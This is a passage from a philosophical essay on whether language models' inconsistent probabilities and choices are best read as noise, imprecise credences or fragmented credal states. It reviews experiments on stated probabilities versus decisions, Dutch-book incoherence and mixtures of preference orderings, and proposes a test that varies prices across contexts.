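They assume that all 16 answers about a case depend on one latent credence z. For each decision, they use the rule

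log odds of acting = a + b × log(z / (1 − z)),

where b must be positive. Each question has its own a and b, which allows a model to be more reluctant to act on some wordings than on others. The numerical probabilities that the model states scatter around z itself, which keeps the scale tied to probability.

Smolin and Wilder held back a fifth of the cases for testing. For each one, they inferred z from the probability and the two ratios and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put most pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²).

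Weaker models were more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to acting whenever z was above a threshold and not acting when it was below. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers.

A separate a and b for every question still leave the noise reading a lot of freedom, so I find the transfer tests more convincing. In these, the same a and b apply to every decision, and the chance of acting depends only on how far z is from the break-even probability t:

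log odds of acting = a + b × [log(z / (1 − z)) − log(t / (1 − t))].

This is our logistic rule with log odds in place of the credence and the price. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of wording a decision and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with two domains and a third, and then predicted answers when both the wording and the domain were new. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when Smolin and Wilder had fitted the rule to questions of the same kind.

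For strong models, then, the noise reading passes a test it could have failed. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve for each question and a second latent number for each case. Neither noticeably improved the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain.

### What the experiment leaves open

A band might still add something, even though it also takes two numbers to describe, because its width works differently from Smolin and Wilder's second number. For any given question, their second number always pushes the log odds of acting in the same direction. Under a fair coin, widening a band that already contains the break-even probability has no effect. Widening one that doesn't can bring the chance of acting closer to one half, which makes the system less likely to act if its credences were all above the break-even probability and more likely to act if they were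 all below it. Smolin and Wilder's two-number model can't represent this properly.

The more flexible curves could have revealed a plateau only if it was wide. Each curve consists of straight segments (on the log-odds scale) that meet at fixed values of z, including 0.03, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. A plateau from 0.15 to 0.25 around the break-even probability of 0.20 would fall within a single segment, so the curve would smooth it into a slope. Each model also answered each question only once per case, so the data can't show whether it would have chosen differently if offered the same bet again.

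The models' choices were also limited, since they could decline a bet but couldn't take the other side or answer "neither". Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which their program couldn't read all 16 answers. This hardly affected most models, but it left only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If some answers were unreadable because a model wouldn't commit to a choice, the analysis excluded cases that might have shown imprecise credences.

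### When stated probabilities and decisions disagree

Smolin and Wilder based their restrictions on *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), in which Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions could come from the probability it states. They consider a broad class of roughly rational agents, of which the logistic rule is a special case. An agent's utilities may depend on the action and on whether the patient has the condition, but not on the other details of the case. This excludes agents that value doing whatever they do.

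Any agent in this class whose stated probability is its real credence must meet two conditions:

- Once we know the stated probability, the agent's decision tells us nothing more about whether the patient has the condition.
- As the stated probability rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient has the condition.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that these two conditions are essentially all that can be tested using only the stated probabilities, the decisions and the true outcomes. They applied both conditions to four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 with high or minimal reasoning, giving 16 combinations of task and model.

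All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, and about 15 per cent for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, the results were unclear for six, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

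Imprecise credences could explain why the models failed the first condition, since a single stated number would leave something out, but noise in the stated number would have the same effect. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, a model's answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. If each answer is a noisy measurement of one credence, a decision from a separate conversation is another measurement, so it should contain extra information. Smolin and Wilder found little extra information in the decisions of capable models after inferring z from all 16 answers, though they used different tasks and a different measure.

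A standard deviation of 0.10 is also large enough to cause a lot of wavering. If a system acted on a credence that was normally distributed around 0.5 with this standard deviation, it would buy about 20, 14, 6 and 0 times at our four prices.

Yamin and colleagues let the models defer instead of giving a diagnosis, but an agent with a precise credence might also defer. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and deferring is worth 0.6, the agent should defer whenever its credence is between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers didn't tell the models what deferring was worth, so we can't infer from the deferrals whether the models' credences were imprecise.

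### How incoherent are stated probabilities?

A model's stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured this in *Dutch Books for Language Models* by calculating how much money someone could make by betting against those probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

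Fifteen models each received the previous 60 daily returns of a stock and answered 14 questions about the next day's return. The questions covered four ranges of possible returns and combinations of those ranges, each in a separate session. The test covered 100 pairings of a stock with a date. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either of them. Someone who split a dollar of stakes equally across three bets at these odds, one on each range and one against the combination, would make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents.

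The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit also measures how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set. On average, the closest probability function came within 0.2 percentage points of every answer from GPT-OSS-120B, but missed at least one answer from Mistral Small 3.2 by about 20 points. If an interpreter treats each answer as a value from the model's band for that event, at least one band must be at least as wide as this distance. GPT-OSS-120B's answers to these questions therefore contain very little inconsistency for imprecise credences to explain, while Mistral's contain a lot.

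The amount of incoherence also depends on the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding irrelevant remarks could increase the profit about tenfold. One of the largest increases came from a remark in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the profit.

Random scatter doesn't explain most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions five times, 95 per cent of the answers were the same every time, and averaging the five answers reduced the profit only modestly. Independent errors should have varied between repetitions and partly cancelled out. A band with a random picking rule should also have made the answers vary, and Mahtani would expect someone with imprecise credences to waver too. Noise could still explain the incoherence if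 each question had its own constant error, like the separate a and b in Smolin and Wilder's model. But separate errors for every question could be chosen to fit any set of answers, so the interpreter would have to show that the errors follow a rule that also predicts the answers to new questions.

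## Fragmentation into several credal states

Many of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherent answers stayed the same when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, which is hard to explain as random scatter. On the fragmentation reading, a system has several credal states, and the context determines which one guides a choice. For example, a system might buy the ticket on R at 0.60 while planning a picnic but refuse it at 0.40 while placing bets, because the state it uses for planning picnics gives R a credence of at least 0.60 and the state it uses for betting gives R a credence of at most 0.40.

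### One credence function for each context

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start by observing that we can often use a piece of information for one purpose but not another. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. Neither "Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" nor its denial predicts both responses.

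Elga and Rayo describe Jack with an access table. Each row pairs a type of choice situation with the information he can use in it. To represent degrees of belief, each row gives a credence function, and the agent should maximise expected utility under the function for its current situation. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also by Elga and Rayo, develops this into a decision theory for agents who don't see all the logical consequences of what they believe. Schwarz thinks fragmentation is a promising, though crudely simplified, way to model a chess player who fails to notice that a move allows an easy checkmate.

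A representor and an access table are both collections of credence functions, but only the access table assigns each function to a situation. Under a permissive rule, a representor settles a choice only when all its functions agree, while each function in an access table settles the choices in its own row regardless of the other rows. Suppose the ticket on R costs 0.50. A representor with a band from 0.4 to 0.6 for R leaves the choice open in every situation. A system whose credence in R is 0.6 when planning a picnic and 0.4 when betting must buy the ticket in the first situation and refuse it in the second.

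Elga and Rayo also describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. If we called her uncertain, we would wrongly expect her to hesitate. If we said she believes both descriptions, we couldn't distinguish her from a witness who picks fat, beardless men and describes thin, bearded ones. A representor that contains 0.4 and 0.6 has the same limitation, since it would fit our system equally well if the system's credences for picnics and bets were swapped.

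### A fragment for every choice

An access table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. He imagines a man called Magellan who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two streets are parallel. Some of the directions Magellan gives would be right if the streets were parallel, and others would be right if they weren't. A defender of fragmentation says that his belief that they are parallel is in a separate fragment, which guides him only when it is active. But Norby argues that being active, in this theory, just means guiding behaviour. If so, the explanation is only that Magellan acts as if the streets were parallel when he is disposed to act that way.

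A defender could specify when each fragment becomes active, for instance when Magellan sees a particular landmark. Norby replies that we could then predict Magellan's behaviour from the landmark, without the fragment. It also isn't enough to say that a belief guides behaviour in some circumstances. Someone who knows that a man's tooth isn't gold may go along with "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation moving, and so act for the moment as if it were. Murez, in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, also acknowledges the risk that fragments will turn out either to explain little or to be empirically refuted.

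Elga and Rayo accept that an access table could become a mere list of dispositions. They say the rows should be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe those dispositions systematically. They don't try to match the rows to parts of the mind.

Suppose we offer our ten tickets once in each of two contexts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of buying and refusing. If the system has one precise credence in each context, only 11 × 11 = 121 patterns fit. If we instead divide the 20 offers into ten contexts with two prices in each, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns fit, or about 6 per cent. If every offer has its own context, every pattern fits.

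This suggests a reply to Norby. An interpreter of a language model can write the contexts herself before she sees any choices, so she can say when a fragment is active without mentioning the behaviour it is supposed to explain. She can use the credence she attributes in a context to predict what the system will do at ten different prices, which she couldn't do from the context alone, and she can check that credence against prices she hasn't yet tried. If a fragment covers only one choice, she can't use it to predict any others.

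### How many orderings explain any choice?

If the interpreter can decide after each choice which fragment was responsible, she needs only two fragments, one with credence 0 and one with credence 1. Together they recommend every possible purchase and refusal at prices from 0 to 1. A choice then fits whenever at least one fragment recommends it, which is the same condition as E-admissibility.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study the same freedom for preferences. They suppose that we know what someone would choose from every possible menu drawn from a finite set of N options. They ask how many rankings of all N options it takes for every choice to rank highest on its menu under at least one of them.

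With N options, N orderings are always enough, because each option can be first in one ordering, which then explains every choice of that option. In fact, N − 1 are enough. Let b be an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For every other option, we make an ordering with that option first and b second. Any choice other than b is explained by the ordering that puts it first. If the person chooses b, the menu isn't the full one, so some option x must be missing, and b is the best available option in the ordering that puts x first.

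Suppose, for instance, that someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X, and X from all three. Two orderings, X > Y > Z and Z > Y > X, explain all four choices. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options N grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings approaches zero. A pattern that needs only a few orderings is therefore unusual when there are many options and we know the choice from every menu.

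But the task is far too easy when each offer has only two options. Any ordering and its reverse together explain every possible set of choices between pairs, since one of the two always ranks the chosen option higher.

The number of orderings can also be a poor guide to how simple the behaviour is. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a simple rule, but Kalai and colleagues show that explaining their choices from N slices takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is 6 for 50 slices. By contrast, two orderings explain the choices of a diner who prefers chicken to steak but switches to steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Kalai and colleagues think this explanation is appealing partly because there is an easy way to tell which ordering applies, namely whether the menu includes frog's legs.

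*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* considers models in which several utility functions combine to produce each choice. It finds that, under an additional assumption, generically at most five "reasons" are needed per "mistake". An interpreter who can add reasons whenever she finds mistakes can therefore usually accommodate inconsistent data.

### Jokes, dilemmas, cities and isotopes

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) avoids much of this freedom by predicting how often a model makes each choice. The study tested seven open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models compared pairs of items in four tasks, each with 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had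 more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The self-driving car dilemmas came from Moral Machine, a large online experiment on human moral judgements.

Chawla and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian. They repeated each version several times and labelled the items with random letters. The models had to choose one item, and the researchers discarded any answer the program couldn't read.

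If a model has a single ordering and independent noise, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose it picks joke A over joke B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. A is then at least as far above C as B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, it violates the condition by 20 percentage points.

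Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all groups of three items. To estimate how large the average would be by chance, they ranked the items by how often each one won, fitted a curve on which the higher-ranked item's chance of winning never falls as the gap in rank grows, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve. The actual average was significantly larger than chance in nearly all combinations of model and task.

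Different wordings or orders don't explain the excess, because it remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each combination of wording and order separately. But its size varied a lot. In the median condition, it was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

### One credence function can fail the test

For the factual tasks, even a perfectly rational system with a single precise credence function can fail this test. Suppose it thinks that three rankings of cities A, B and C by population are equally likely:

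- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A is larger than B in two of the three rankings, B is larger than C in two, and C is larger than A in two. A system that wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Its answers form a cycle even though its credences are coherent. The three rankings are ways the world might be, and the system can be uncertain between them with only one state of belief. Chawla and colleagues say that a well-calibrated model should produce no intransitivity on factual questions, but that doesn't follow if the model is uncertain.

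Noise that affects several comparisons in the same way can also cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a system's credence in R fluctuates, and it chooses between a ticket on R at 0.40, the same ticket at 0.41, and a ticket on an unrelated proposition. It will always prefer the cheaper ticket on R to the more expensive one, because their values rise and fall together. But if it prefers the more expensive ticket to the unrelated one 60 per cent of the time, it might prefer the cheaper ticket to the unrelated one only 61 per cent of the time, whereas the condition requires 100 per cent.

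### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the model draws ordering k with some fixed probability. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α, and otherwise chooses by the logistic rule, with each item's score θ in that ordering in place of an expected utility. The probability that it picks item i over item j under ordering k is

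α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))),

where α and the scores may differ from one ordering to another. The overall probability is the average across the orderings, weighted by how often the model draws each one. These weights are the same for every pair, so an interpreter can't choose an ordering afterwards to suit each answer.

The fitting procedure favours a small number of orderings. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. An asterisk marks results where they report that the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

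| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

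Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering on the dilemmas favours saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Human participants' answers split into three orderings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, resembles Gemma 4 31B's, while another, with 26 per cent, favours saving doctors and executives instead. Gemma 3 12B's orderings are harder to interpret. One favours saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

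The orderings of cities look less like rival points of view. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion about particular items. If Denver's position varies widely while most other cities keep theirs, we could describe the model as having one ordering and a very unstable estimate for Denver. Such an estimate would also break strong stochastic transitivity. The model might always place one middling city above another, but place either of them above Denver only 59 per cent of the time.

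The largest numbers in the table are the least reliable. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data generated from known orderings, it recovered the orderings well in most conditions. It did less well with five orderings, especially similar ones, and badly when most choices were coin tosses. An effective number of 4.89 is almost the maximum the method allows.

### Where the extra orderings help

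Adding orderings nearly always improves the fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the models to the answers about the pairs in four groups, and predicted how often each item would be chosen in the fifth group's pairs. They repeated this for each group. They compared the mixture with a single ordering, both with and without the coin tosses.

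The mixture did at least as well as both alternatives in most combinations of model and task. The improvement was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say the advantage disappears where the fitted mixtures have close to one ordering, but this doesn't match their own counts. Four of the seven models have an effective number of about 2 or more orderings on city populations, and four do on jokes. An interpreter therefore shouldn't treat the number of orderings as the number of credal states without checking that the extra orderings improve predictions.

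The transitivity test and the mixture also give conflicting results in places. OLMo 3 7B had one of the larger excess shortfalls on half-lives, about 8 percentage points, yet the mixture showed only one ordering there. Having several orderings therefore doesn't seem to explain why the model failed the test.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, and that nobody has independently validated the orderings it finds. They suggest looking for signs of these orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. They claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings.

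### Fragments or members picked at random?

Even if a mixture predicts a system's choices well, this needn't favour fragmentation over a representor. Suppose one state of belief contains several credence functions, and the system draws one at random for each choice and acts on it. If the functions recommend the same choices as the orderings and have the same weights, this system will make each choice with the probability the mixture predicts, so more data of the same kind couldn't distinguish the two.

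The fragmentation reading also claims that the context determines which state guides the choice, whereas the mixture contains no contexts. If each wording called up a single ordering, the excess shortfall should disappear within each wording. It doesn't, so fragments that correspond to the wordings can't be the whole explanation. A defender of fragmentation would have to find the relevant contexts elsewhere, such as in the pair of items or in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

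### Branching from the same reasoning

To test the effect of this reasoning directly, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases from each of their three domains without requiring a numerical answer. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case, then continued from each one five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

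About half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the model's reasoning before it answered. The rest remained even when that reasoning was identical. If the standard deviation were 0.10, removing the half due to reasoning would reduce it only to about 0.07.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one. They again predicted a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers came after the same piece of reasoning. Answers that came after different pieces of reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value in most settings.

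This shows that a piece of reasoning can put a model into a state that affects many later answers, as we would expect of a fragment. But the model's credence may instead have changed during the reasoning. Jack already has his different dispositions before anyone asks him about his neighbour, whereas the model produces its reasoning partly at random. And if, as Goldstein holds, each conversation is roughly its own agent, the branches may be several agents with one credence each.

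An access table with a row for every possible piece of reasoning would also be far too fine-grained. The fragmentation reading would gain support if the reasoning fell into a few recognisable kinds, such as reasoning focused on a patient's age or on the absence of diabetes, and each kind led to similar credences in new cases. If the probabilities spread out smoothly, a single fluctuating credence would explain them just as well. The one-half figure measures how much the reasoning matters but doesn't show whether it falls into kinds.

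### Do the two studies disagree?

Chawla and colleagues found that extra orderings often improve predictions, while Smolin and Wilder found no noticeable benefit from a second latent number. But they were looking for different kinds of inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder's method can't detect conflicts between cases, because each case has its own latent credence. Chawla and colleagues looked only for such conflicts, between comparisons of different items.

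Smolin and Wilder also tested for a different kind of extra structure than random switching between credal states. They tested a second number that stays the same for all the answers about a case, which wouldn't capture a model that switches at random between two credal states each time it answers a question. Because they asked each question separately, the switches would mostly look like noise around one number. Their result therefore counts against a second stable factor in each case, but much less against random switching.

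The models also differed. The strongest in Smolin and Wilder's study was GPT-5.6 Terra, while all of Chawla and colleagues' models were fairly small. This can't fully explain the difference in results, since the second number didn't help Smolin and Wilder's weaker models either. The results hardly conflict for Gemma 3 12B, the only model in both studies. Chawla and colleagues found a single ordering for it on jokes, cities and half-lives, and close to two on moral dilemmas, which Smolin and Wilder didn't test because their domains were all factual.

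Neither study fitted a representor with a decision rule to the models' choices and tested it on new ones, so neither shows whether imprecise credences would have predicted those choices better than noise or fragmentation.

### An experiment that crosses prices with contexts

An interpreter could compare all three readings in one experiment by varying both prices and contexts. She would choose two contexts in advance, such as planning a picnic and managing a budget, and make the same offers in both. The contexts shouldn't contain evidence about R, since a system that gets such evidence should change its credence. They also shouldn't include instructions to play a character, because playing a role is more like going along with the gold tooth than like having a belief.

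Suppose she makes each offer 20 times in each context, in separate conversations. The table shows the expected number of purchases under four hypotheses, with picnics before the slash and budgets after it. On the noise reading, the system has a credence of 0.5 and k = 11. Two hypotheses give it a representor with a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Inside that band, the system flips a fair coin under one hypothesis and refuses by default under the other. The fragmented system has a credence of 0.6 in the picnic context and 0.4 in the budget context.

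The last two rows give the number of pairs of offers, out of 20, in which the system refuses both. The interpreter pairs an offer to buy the ticket on R at 0.50 with a separate offer to sell it at 0.50, and adds the same bonus, or sweetener, for accepting either.

| Offer | Noise | Representor, fair coin | Representor, refusal by default | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy R at 0.30 | 18 / 18 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
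| Buy R at 0.45 | 13 / 13 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Buy R at 0.55 | 7 / 7 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Buy R at 0.70 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Buy not-R at 0.45 | 13 / 13 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 |
| Refuses to buy and to sell R, 5-cent bonus | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Refuses to buy and to sell R, 15-cent bonus | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With the contexts pooled, the fragmented system buys half the time at 0.45 and 0.55, just like the representor with a fair coin. Within each context, however, it always makes the same choice at a given price. A system that tossed a fair coin would have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of matching the fragmented system's 80 choices at those two prices.

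The offer on not-R is included because a context might make the system more willing to buy any ticket. Suppose the noisy system's log odds of buying go up by 2 when it plans picnics and down by 2 when it manages a budget. It would then buy the ticket on R at 0.45 about 19 times for picnics and 4 times for budgets, which looks like fragmentation. But it would buy the ticket on not-R as often as the ticket on R in each context, whereas a system with a higher credence in R for picnics should be less willing to buy the ticket on not-R in that context.

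Real results will probably be messier. If the system bought at 0.45 and 0.55 on 15 of 20 occasions for picnics and 5 of 20 for budgets, the context would clearly matter, but it wouldn't fully determine the choice. The interpreter might then need fragments that each have their own noise or their own band. To stop such combinations from fitting any results at all, she should fit each hypothesis to some of the prices and score it on the others and on new propositions, giving every hypothesis the same allowance for mistakes. With two contexts, each hypothesis has two main numbers to fit: a credence and k, the two ends of a band, or two credences. With ten contexts, the fragmentation hypothesis has ten, while the others still have two.

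She should also repeat part of the experiment with both contexts in the same conversation, moving from the picnic to the budget and changing the price slightly so that the system can't copy its earlier answer. Goldstein could say that she has found two agents who disagree if the credences differ only between conversations, but not if they also differ within one conversation even though the system has learned nothing new about R.
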